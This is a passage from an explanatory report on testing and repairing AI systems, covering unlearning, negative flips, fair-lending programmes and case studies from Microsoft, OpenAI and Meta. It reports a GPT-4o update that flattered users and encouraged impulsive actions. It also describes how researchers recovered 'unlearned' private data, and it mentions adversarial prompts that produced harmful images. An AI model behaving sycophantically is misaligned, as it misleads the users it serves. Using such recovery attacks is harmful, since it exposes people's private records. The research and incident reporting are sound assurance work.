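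The surest way to remove one letter's influence on a model is to retrain the model without it. This is practical for the lender because its engineers only have to repeat the fine-tuning, starting from the supplier's original model. A company that trained the whole model itself might have to repeat months of work. Researchers have therefore developed unlearning, which alters a finished model so that it behaves as if it had never been trained on certain records.

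Unlearning often hides information without removing it. For *On the Recoverability of Private Information Unlearning in Large Language Models*, Hu, Tian and colleagues (2026) invented 400 people, each with a year of birth, a blood type, a Canadian postcode and a social insurance number. They trained two language models to memorise all of these details, then tried to remove some of them with five unlearning methods.

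Several of these methods run training backwards, making the correct answer less likely at each step. A model treated with one such method produced nonsense when asked for the forgotten postcodes, and appeared to have lost them. But the method had pushed the correct characters to the bottom of the model's ranking. When the researchers allowed only letters or digits, as the postcode format required, and took the least likely character each time, they recovered nearly 97% of the postcode information.

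Another method trained the model to refuse. When the researchers made the model answer with digits, its score for years of birth fell from 0.82 to 0.03, on a scale where 1 means forgotten and 0 means fully recovered. A third method resisted these simple attacks better, but a wider search still got closer to the true postcodes than random guessing did.

The postcode test covered only five people, with four wordings of each question, so the 97% is a rough figure. The researchers could also see the probability of every character. A customer using the chatbot can't see this, but anyone with a copy of the model can, including a supplier. Hu and colleagues also trained a model without the records to be forgotten. The same attack didn't change its postcode score, which is good evidence that the unlearned models still contained the information.

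Ordinary questions can also recover facts that a model was supposed to have forgotten. *Can LLMs Truly Forget?* (2026) tested four unlearning methods with prompts designed to get round them. The prompts recovered the information between 72.8% and 84.3% of the time on average, compared with 87.5% for a model without unlearning.

One answer that leaks nothing is not enough to close a privacy finding. *REBEL* (2026) describes earlier work in which facts a model was supposed to have forgotten reappeared when testers sampled many answers, even though the model's most likely answer was safe. Testers need hundreds of attempts to catch a rare leak.

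The tests can also make unlearning look worse than it is. Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, found that some tests put so much new information into a model that they may reteach it the forgotten facts, and that results varied from task to task. The lender can check for the first problem by running the same test on a model that never saw the letter. If both models reveal the same amount, the test is supplying the information.

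### Further training, filters and instructions

The lender can repair its chatbot by training it further or by putting controls around it. An instruction such as "never quote customers' letters" takes minutes to add, but a customer may find wording that bypasses it. A filter checks each answer before the customer sees it. Hu and colleagues point out that changing the prompt or the way a model selects words leaves the original model unchanged, so it still contains the information.

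Suppose 500 of 10,000 answers are unacceptable, and a filter that takes a day to build catches 90% of them but also blocks 1% of the good ones. Customers then receive 50 bad answers and lose 95 good ones, and the share of bad answers falls from 5% to about 0.5%. However, the filter may miss the same kind of answer every time, so one group of customers could receive most of the remaining 50.

Further training changes the chatbot's own behaviour, but it takes longer and can cause failures on unrelated questions. It may also make the chatbot refuse too many requests. If the lender trains it on hundreds of refusals to discuss other customers, it may refuse to tell people their own balance. The training examples should therefore include similar requests that the chatbot ought to answer.

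The lender can add a filter to contain the failure the same day the testers confirm it, then train the chatbot further. The finding should stay open in the meantime, because another team might use the same model without the filter. If the fault is elsewhere in the product, such as in a search that returns the wrong customer's file, the lender should correct it there and leave the model alone.

### When one repair damages another attribute

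A model has one set of parameters, so a repair that changes them for one purpose can affect everything else the model does. Laufer and colleagues measured this in their search for fairer models. Among logistic regressions, a simple model often used for credit, choosing the one with the smallest gap narrowed the gap by 1.7 percentage points but reduced accuracy by 1.9 points. But the random forests became both fairer and more accurate, so engineers can't assume either result.

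Other combinations carry risks similar to those that differential privacy poses for small groups. Adversarial training makes a model confident about inputs close to its training records, which can make those records easier to identify in a membership test. Hu and colleagues found that the unlearning settings that made it hardest to recover the removed information often made the model much less useful.

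After any repair that changes the model's parameters, the lender should therefore rerun all three test families, including tests that seem unrelated to the repair. After a change to a filter or the application form, it can limit the rerun to tests that pass through that part of the product.

### Counting what an update breaks

An update can improve the average and still fail people whom the old version served well. Suppose the lender's credit model makes the right prediction for 9,000 of 10,000 past borrowers, and a new version for 9,200. The new version may have corrected 500 mistakes and made 300 new ones. Researchers call each new mistake a negative flip:

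negative flip rate = cases the old version got right and the new one gets wrong ÷ all cases

Here the rate is 3%, although accuracy rose from 90% to 92%. The testers can calculate the rate only if they keep the result of every case, because two average scores don't show which cases changed.

Negative flips occur even when engineers change nothing deliberately. In *Positive-Congruent Training* (2020), Yan, Xiong and colleagues trained the same type of image model twice on the same photographs. The two versions had almost the same error rate, about 30%, but the second misclassified 6.44% of photographs that the first had classified correctly. Negative flips can also occur when engineers add training data, the kind of update examined in *Targeting Negative Flips in Active Learning using Validation Sets* (2024).

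Yan and colleagues also compare the rate with what chance would produce:

relative rate = negative flip rate ÷ (old accuracy × new error rate)

For the lender this is 3% ÷ (90% × 8%), or about 42%. If the new version's mistakes had fallen at random, it would have broken 720 cases instead of 300.

To reduce negative flips, the researchers penalised the new model for differing from the old one, more heavily where the old one had been right. This method, called focal distillation, cut the negative flip rate from 6.44% to 2.35% and raised the error rate by only 0.2 points. Replacing an old ensemble of averaged models with a new one gave a lower flip rate, 1.70%, and reduced the error rate to about 26%, but the new ensemble had about 16 times as many parameters as a single model. *ELODI* (2022) aims for the same benefit while running only one model. Simply giving more weight to cases that the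 old model got right was unreliable: it lowered the flip rate slightly on one set of photographs but raised it from 7.77% to 11.07% on another.

These methods copy the old model, so engineers should not use them on decisions they are trying to correct. If the old credit model wrongly refused women after a career break, the new one must be able to decide those applications differently.

An update can also make a model less robust on individual cases. *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates* (2024) describes these losses as "robustness negative flips". The testers first need to run the old version of the chatbot twice, because its answers vary, which will produce some flips even without an update.

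The lender should check which applicants' decisions changed, as well as how many. The corrected credit model approves 60 more of the 1,000 women in the test, but it may have approved 90 who were previously refused and refused 30 who were previously approved. If most of those 30 are self-employed, the correction has created a new problem. Some failures should never return once fixed, such as an attack that once made the chatbot reveal a customer's balance.

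### Fitting a model to the test

Engineers who try many versions against the same test will eventually find one that passes by luck. If k versions are equally good and each score has a standard error of s, the best score will exceed the true value by up to about:

s × √(2 ln k)

For 150 versions, this is about 3.2 standard errors. In the lender's first test, the logarithm of the ratio had a standard error of 0.039. If all 150 versions had a true ratio of 0.75, the best could therefore show a ratio of about 0.85, the same as the corrected model's. The excess is usually smaller in practice, because versions that make similar decisions about the same applicants have similar sampling errors.

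Laufer and colleagues give a more extreme example of fitting, in which a rule approves everyone known to have repaid in one dataset and everyone in a second dataset. The rule is perfectly accurate on the first and has no gap on the second, but it is useless for new applicants.

The best defence is to test the chosen version on fresh data. The engineers can choose among their versions using one dataset, and the testers then test only the chosen version on another that nobody has used. When Laufer and colleagues did this with the income data, the model with the smallest gap on the first dataset also had the smallest gap on the second in only 30% to 73% of searches. A lender that chose a model in good faith may therefore learn later that it rejected a fairer one.

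Companies can also limit how many times engineers run a bias test. One lawyer told Black and colleagues about a tool that estimates bias for engineers without showing them anyone's race. The company caps its use because an engineer could "run iterations through 150 different times" and learn about applicants' race indirectly. The cap also limits how far engineers can fit a model to the test.

Coarse feedback is useful when fresh data are scarce. *The Ladder* (2015) describes a method for machine-learning competitions that reports a new score only when it beats the previous best by a set margin, and otherwise repeats the old one. If the lender's margin is 0.02 and three versions have ratios of 0.75, 0.76 and 0.78, the engineers see 0.75, 0.75 and 0.78. This keeps them from reacting to small changes that are mostly noise, but they may abandon a repair that was slowly working.

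The method's formal guarantee isn't much use to the lender. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) proves it for a margin that depends on the number of versions and cases. With 150 versions and 3,000 cases, that margin is about 0.16, larger than the improvement the lender needs. The lender would have to pick a smaller margin by judgement and still run the final test on fresh data.

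### What closes a finding

Before closing the fairness finding, the assurance function should have evidence that:

- the engineers identified the cause, and a check supports their explanation
- the new version passed the original test on fresh data, under the original pass mark
- it also passed the other test families, and someone reviewed its negative flips
- the lawyers approved the correction
- the version now deciding applications is the one that passed

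The last item is easy to overlook. If the lender's website still calls the old model, or uses the new one with the old cut-off, the test results don't apply to the system that applicants are using. The testers can send a few invented applications through the live system and compare the scores with those from the test.

Removing the career-break variable is a corrective action, because it removes the cause of this failure. Preventive action is meant to stop similar failures elsewhere. The lender's staff should ask why their review of variables allowed the career-break variable. Perhaps they had put it on the yellow list, but nobody was responsible for the extra analysis. The lender could then refuse to train any model until someone has signed off on each yellow-list variable, and check whether its other models use employment gaps. It also needs to set a date to check whether the correction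 worked, for example by calculating the approval ratio for real applicants three months after release. If the ratio has fallen below the pass mark, the assurance function should reopen the finding.

### Agreeing updates in advance

Updates are easier to control if the lender agrees on the tests before anyone builds the new version. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets makers of medical devices do this through a predetermined change control plan. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) recommends that a plan describe the intended changes, their possible effects, and how the maker will develop, validate and introduce them.

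The FDA reviews the plan when the maker applies to sell the device. As Ballard Spahr's *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* explains, the maker can then update the device's AI software without a new marketing application for each change the plan covers. The FDA first issued the guidance in December 2024 and published the current version on 18 August 2025, according to National Law Review's *FDA Final Guidance on PCCP* (2025).

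The FDA's plans don't apply to loans, but the lender could use the same idea internally. Its model team and assurance function might agree on this plan for the credit model:

| Change | Required tests | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly retraining with the same variables | All three families, on fresh data | Existing pass marks; AUC of at least 0.765; no more than 1% of approvals become refusals |
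| New spellings in the table of employers' names | Robustness | Harmless changes alter no more than 1% of decisions |
| A new variable, cut-off or type of loan | Outside the plan | Full review before release |

The engineers then know what they have to achieve, and managers can't negotiate a weaker test when a release is late. The assurance team still runs the tests, so the plan speeds up approval without letting the model team approve its own work.

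A plan can also let a model get worse in small steps. If the approval ratio falls by 0.005 with each monthly update, no single change looks serious, but after a year the ratio has fallen by 0.06. The testers should compare each update with a fixed reference version as well as with the previous one. The plan should also expire after a year, so that the lender has to decide whether its tests and limits still suit current applicants.

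## What these programmes have changed in practice

US lenders have been testing credit models for discrimination for decades, so their fair lending teams are probably the oldest programmes of this kind. Black and colleagues published the first detailed account of how these teams work. They contacted more than 100 practitioners through their own networks and referrals from earlier interviewees, and 35 agreed to interviews of up to an hour. Eleven were mainly engineers, seven were lawyers, seven were regulators, and ten worked for third parties such as software vendors. Together they had experience of dozens of organisations.

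The study records what people said about their work, and the researchers did not test any models. Nobody from a small lender or a state regulator took part. People in legally sensitive jobs may also have left out the worst of their work or described the best of it. All the interviews took place before the CFPB removed disparate impact from Regulation B, so they describe the programmes under the older rule.

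### How lenders rate and test their models

Everyone who worked at an institution covered by fair lending law described a unit responsible for preventing discrimination. Companies outside those laws do not always have one.

Staff first rate a model's risk by what it does and how directly its output affects a customer, so a model that approves or prices loans gets the deepest review. They then review its variables using the green, yellow and red lists. Ten interviewees, from all four groups, described procedures of this kind.

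Lenders differ much more in how they test outcomes. Several calculate adverse impact ratios or standardised mean differences. One lawyer's institution compares each group's predicted default rate with its past rate, and considers the model low-risk if it does not widen the past gap between groups. This test cannot detect errors in the past records. If staff recorded too many defaults for one group, a model that repeats the error will pass.

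Another lawyer's firm often skips the statistical test when a model uses ordinary credit data. It sees little value in the result, partly because it is not sure what it would change. An engineer said that lenders mostly test for race and sex because regulators seemed satisfied with that, although the law also protects other characteristics.

The interviewees blamed much of this variety on regulators, who told lenders to test but rarely said how. Lenders' practices converged where the CFPB was more specific. Many adopted a method of estimating race from surnames and addresses after the CFPB published a paper on it in 2014.

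### Told to change a model without seeing the analysis

When a model fails, many lenders look for a less discriminatory alternative. Several interviewees thought the usual method of removing one variable at a time was too weak for modern models. A few described developing thousands of candidate models and choosing the fairest of those whose performance fell within a 1% or 2% tolerance. One engineer's firm set a budget for the search and used data on applicants' groups only to compare finished models, an approach its lawyers accepted. Another engineer had used an adversarial method and found it far more effective than removing variables. Neither engineer's account includes figures.

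Many lenders also keep the model team away from the fair lending analysis. They worry that engineers who see data on race might use it in a model, which would be disparate treatment. At some firms the engineers cannot see the test results either. One engineer told Black and colleagues that if a model did badly, its developers "would just be told to change the model" without learning what was wrong. The engineers then guessed at repairs as the two teams went back and forth. Another engineer left a job partly because the testers were so reluctant to talk to the model developers.

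These lenders set up the barrier for legal reasons. It keeps sensitive data out of the model but, like a barrier that protects a held-out set, it also makes the model harder to repair. Some firms have started to relax the barrier. In one arrangement, the engineers build the most accurate model they can, freeze it, and only then run the fairness analysis themselves. Another compromise is the bias estimator with a capped number of runs, which gives engineers a rough result early.

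### When the business says no

A fair lending team usually advises business managers, who make the decision. One engineer said company policy let an executive reject a fairer model as too expensive if the business accepted the legal risk of keeping the original. Several others described the same arrangement. One lawyer did not think lenders were expected to make unprofitable decisions to narrow a gap.

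The business side also tends to decide how much performance a fairer model may lose. Firms seldom set this limit in advance, so the fair lending team has to argue for each case. One interviewee called the question "the source of half of my misery in life." A former regulator knew of several companies that allowed no loss. Another interviewee described modellers who would not consider an alternative that scored 0.49 if the original scored 0.50 on a measure of how well a model separates people who repay from people who default.

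When a lender wants to keep a model with a fairness gap, its staff often write a justification for the regulator. It describes the model, its variables, its performance and the test results, and lists any fairer alternatives they found and why the lender did or did not adopt them. This document is close to a risk acceptance and can be an honest record of a difficult choice. But an engineer who had also worked as a regulator said many institutions mainly wanted "a credible performance" of a search that they could show an examiner. The law encouraged this to some extent by allowing lenders to keep gaps they could justify by a legitimate business need.

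The study's published findings do not include how often a fairer model replaced the original, although the interview guide included a question for engineers about how many times they had seen this happen. That count would be the most direct evidence of whether the searches change which models lenders use.

### Examinations mattered more than lawsuits

Financial regulators can examine a lender routinely, even if no one has complained. They ask for its models, tests and reasons, and can tell it to correct weaknesses. The interviewees considered these examinations a stronger influence than private lawsuits. One lawyer said their institution searched for alternatives and documented the searches probably more to avoid an unpleasant examination than to avoid being sued. The same lawyer said that without the legal risk, "we wouldn't even do this review."

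This is plausible because an applicant who is refused a loan sees only one decision and has little reason to suspect a pattern, while an examiner can ask for all the decisions. Fair lending teams also cited enforcement against other companies when arguing their case internally. When a settlement came out, one team would tell managers that the standard had risen. In insurance, by contrast, an interviewee had seen no regular testing for bias and thought insurers would not start unless required to.

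This system is vulnerable because regulators can stop asking for evidence of fairness. Before the CFPB changed Regulation B, it announced in a memo that it would no longer pursue bias assessments or enforcement based only on statistical evidence. Black and colleagues say this essentially ended the agency's reviews of potential disparate impact. The fair lending teams remained, but they had lost one of their best arguments for getting a model changed.

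### What Microsoft counts

Technology companies have no equivalent of the fair lending examination for most of their products, so outsiders depend on what the companies publish. Microsoft reports that from July 2025 to June 2026 it reviewed nearly 2,500 generative AI products and features before release. In the same period it handled more than 450 cases under its Sensitive Uses programme, which covers AI that could affect someone's legal status or opportunities in life, cause serious physical or psychological injury, or restrict human rights. More than 30% of those cases involved agents or similar systems.

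A product team first answers a few factual questions, and the answers determine which requirements it has to meet. Microsoft says it has added quality checks to this step. These checks matter because a wrong answer could exempt a risky product from tests it needs.

The figures show that the programme reaches many products, but Microsoft's account of the reviews does not give the number of releases blocked or delayed, tests failed, or findings still open at launch. It is therefore unclear how many of the 2,500 products needed repairs. The report also describes a team that halts deployment of its customer service agent if automated checks fall short of the quality bar, but does not indicate whether the team has ever done so.

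### How tests changed an image generator

One of Microsoft's case studies does connect particular tests with particular changes. MAI-Image-1, released in autumn 2025, turns written descriptions into pictures. Its developers were most concerned about violence, nudity and child safety. They first removed harmful pictures from the training data, then tested the model in five steps:

1. They ran the model with no filters and found that hostile prompts could produce a limited number of harmful pictures.
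2. They switched on filters that screen both the prompt and the finished picture. These worked well overall but left some edge cases.
3. They ran internal sets of adversarial prompts through the filtered model. A small number of the results were doubtful, so they added more detectors.
4. They tested the larger set of filters on a public benchmark. It blocked more pictures, and the remaining cases were ambiguous.
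5. They reviewed child safety separately and made the filter stricter, because a prompt such as "people jumping on a trampoline" could produce pictures of children.

MAI-Image-2 followed in spring 2026 with the same basic filters. Reviewers checked more than 2,000 of its pictures by hand and found very few that might be harmful, with no pattern among them. Before offering the model to customers on Microsoft's Foundry platform, the team ran the company's central tests and added further safeguards, including stricter filtering of pictures involving children.

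This is good evidence that testing can change a product, because the developers found specific faults, changed the filters in response, and in at least one case tested again. It is weaker evidence that a separate assurance function makes a difference, because the product team seems to have done much of the testing itself. Separate assessment teams reviewed the results at each release checkpoint, but Microsoft does not say whether they sent anything back.

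The case study also describes its results in words such as "small" and "limited" instead of numbers. A reader can't tell whether the extra detectors blocked ten more pictures or ten thousand, or how many harmless ones the stricter setting blocked. The manual review could also miss rare faults. If a fault appears in one picture in 10,000, a sample of 2,000 has only an 18% chance of containing it, but a popular image generator would still produce it regularly.

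Internal checks also missed a fault in another Microsoft product. Outside researchers discovered that someone could use Copilot to open files without leaving the usual entry in a customer's audit log. Microsoft searched more than 90 million security records, found no evidence that anyone had exploited the fault, and corrected it.

### The GPT-4o update that flattered its users

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, after its own testers had noticed something wrong. The rollout finished on 25 April. The new version was sycophantic, or excessively agreeable. It flattered people, agreed with their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. About 500 million people were then using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

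A longer account, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), describes the checks before launch. The table lists the four that matter most here.

| Check | What it measured | What it found |
|---|---|---|
| Automated evaluations | Mathematics, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness | Generally good results |
| Safety evaluations | Mainly harm caused by malicious users, and answers on subjects such as suicide and health | No test for sycophancy |
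| Trial with a small number of users | Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between answers, patterns of use | Users seemed to like the update |
| Hands-on testing by internal experts | Whether the model's behaviour felt right in use | Some testers thought it felt slightly off |

The expert testers did not name sycophancy as the problem, and some were more concerned about a change in tone and style. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, and its researchers were studying related problems, but nobody had turned that work into a test that new versions had to pass.

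The company therefore had to decide whether good scores outweighed a few people's unease. It launched the update because users in the trial had responded well, and later said this was "the wrong call".

OpenAI thinks several changes combined to cause the fault, though each had looked beneficial on its own. One was a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People sometimes prefer answers that agree with them, so this signal probably rewarded agreement and weakened the main signal that had limited sycophancy. The trial before launch was a poor check for this fault because it relied partly on the same kind of rating, and a model trained to win approval would likely win it in the trial too.

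OpenAI corrected the fault quickly. Late on Sunday 27 April it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the harm, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It then promised several changes to its process:

- It would add tests for sycophancy to the checks before release.
- It would treat faults in behaviour, such as deception or a bad personality, as reasons to block a launch, even when the only evidence was indirect or qualitative.
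- It would give more weight to hands-on testing.
- It would sometimes let volunteers try a version before launch.
- It would publish the known limitations of small updates as well as large ones.

OpenAI published this list on 2 May, only days after the rollback, so it is evidence of what the company intended, not of what it did later. The account is still unusually useful because companies seldom explain why they ignored a warning. The testers were experienced model designers, so this was not a case of managers overruling an independent assurance function, but it shows how little influence a warning has when no test supports it.

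An assurance team can prepare for this. A tester who thinks the new version of the lender's chatbot is too agreeable could have the right to delay its release for two days while colleagues write 100 prompts in which customers propose bad financial decisions. If the new version encourages many more of those decisions than the old one, managers can weigh that difference against the good ratings. If it doesn't, they can release it two days late.

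### Fairness testing at a software company

Most organisations that build AI are not overseen by bank examiners and do not have a staff like Microsoft's. *Software Fairness Testing in Practice* (de Souza Santos, de Morais Leça and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with 22 people at a South American software company of 1,200 employees, conducted in June and early July 2024. The interviewees came from four projects, which involved sign language translation, models for the energy industry, a language model for education, and facial recognition. Nine were data scientists and only four were testers.

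The company had no standard method for fairness testing. Data scientists ran a test, adjusted the model and ran another, while professional testers mostly helped think of scenarios. On one project, the team altered people's shirts, positions and hands in images to see whether the system still worked. On others, staff created artificial examples of people missing from the data.

Some interviewees named accuracy, precision and recall as their measures of bias. These measure how well a model performs and reveal unfairness only if someone calculates them separately for each group. One interviewee warned that overall accuracy can hide poor performance when the data are unbalanced. Several admitted that they had not properly tested how models handle sharp changes in conditions, such as very different lighting.

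A common complaint was that pressure for quick results left people too little time to investigate bias in depth. They also lacked data on under-represented groups, suitable tools and colleagues experienced in this kind of testing.

The interviews lasted only 15 to 25 minutes, and all the participants worked for one company, so the study can't show how common these problems are. The researchers also used a language model for the first round of coding and checked a fifth of the quotations it extracted. Even so, the company differed markedly from the lenders, whose staff disagreed about methods and thresholds. Its employees were still working out who should do the testing.

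### Measuring outcomes before and after

No published study appears to have compared a company's products before and after it set up an internal assurance programme. The closest evidence concerns a change Meta had to make under a 2022 settlement with the US Justice Department, in a case about discrimination in how its system decided who saw housing ads. Meta agreed to bring the audience of each housing ad closer to the mix of people eligible to see it. Its system now does this by adjusting the advertiser's bids while the ad is running.

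The settlement defines the remaining gap as the share of an ad's showings that would have to move from one group to another to match the eligible audience. If women are 50% of that audience but receive 60% of the showings, the gap is 10%.

In *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025) ran the same ads with and without the correction. They took six non-housing ads and labelled one copy of each as a housing ad, which switched the correction on. They repeated this with three audiences, once to study race and once to study sex, for 36 pairs in total. Each ad ran for a day on a budget of $20.

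The correction worked by the settlement's measure. The racial gap was above 10% in all 18 pairs without the correction, but fell below 10% in every pair with it, and below 5% in 15. The gaps between the sexes were mostly small even without it.

But the corrected ads reached 9.8% fewer people on average, and the cost of reaching each person rose by 12%. Without the correction, one ad for a hair product went disproportionately to Black users and to women. In four of its six pairs, the correction reduced reach in both groups being compared. The gap narrowed partly because fewer people saw the ad, and that does not count as a failure under the settlement.

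Meta had also extended the correction to job and credit ads, which the settlement did not require. When Imana and colleagues labelled the hair product ad as a housing ad, Black users made up 43% to 44% of its audience. With a job or credit label, the figure was 55% to 60%, not far below the 60% to 65% with no correction. The voluntary correction therefore left a gap of more than 10%.

These results come from small, short campaigns, and the comparison of job and credit ads used only one ad with three audiences. The researchers could not see Meta's figures for the eligible audience, so they estimated the target from the average audience of the corrected ads. This may make the correction look more exact than it is. Even so, the racial gap narrowed in every pair, which is unlikely to be due to chance.

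The settlement also shows how a badly chosen pass mark can weaken a correction. It counts how many times an ad is shown, not how many people see it, so an ad shown once each to 100 men and 100 times to one woman would count as perfectly balanced. It also lets Meta miss the 10% target for race on 19% of the larger housing ads, however large those ads are. Imana and colleagues used data on political ads to estimate that the largest 19% could account for 79% of all showings, though they do not claim that Meta takes advantage of this. An outside reviewer checks compliance, but it relies on totals that Meta supplies and runs no ads of its own.

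Meta made its correction to comply with a court settlement, so the correction can't show what internal testers achieve. An organisation could measure their effect by saving each model as its engineers first submitted it and comparing it with the version used after testing. For the lender's credit model, the ratio of approval rates rose from 0.75 to 0.85 between those versions. A table of such pairs for every model, including unchanged ones, would show how much the assurance team had altered. It would miss any faults that engineers removed before submission because they expected a test.

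### A floor of practice or defensible paperwork

The evidence supports two readings. The more favourable is that these programmes set a minimum standard that would not otherwise exist. Lenders covered by the law employ people to look for discrimination, and they review variables and test at least some of their riskiest models. The software company had no settled procedure, and the interviewee who knew insurance had seen no regular testing in that industry. These comparisons between different industries and countries are rough, but they agree with what the lenders' staff said about why they do the work. A variable review can also keep an unfair input out of a model from the start, which a count of corrected models would not show.

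There is also good evidence for the less favourable reading, that the programmes mostly produce documents that protect the company. Some lenders remove one variable at a time, reject any change that reduces performance and write a memo explaining why the original model is acceptable. One of them often skips the statistical test. Microsoft's totals fit either reading, because a review that only fills in a form counts the same as one that changes a product.

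The evidence suggests that companies do look for faults, as the favourable reading holds, but that many don't correct the ones they find. Testing is fairly cheap and gives a company something to show a regulator. A correction can cost money or delay a launch, and the people who would be affected usually decide whether to make it. The firms that searched thousands of candidates show that faults don't have to go uncorrected, but it isn't possible to tell from the interviews how many such firms there are.

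Paperwork that would otherwise only protect the lender can be useful if someone outside the business reads it. If a memo records that a fairer model existed, an examiner can question the decision not to use it, and a manager who expects that question may decide differently.

The CFPB's withdrawal will therefore test both readings. State law and the Fair Housing Act still give many lenders a reason to look for unfair gaps, but fewer federal examiners will ask what they found. If lenders keep replacing unfair models, their programmes have become part of how they build credit models. The critics will have been right about the programmes' purpose if lenders keep the teams and the reports but stop searching for alternative models.
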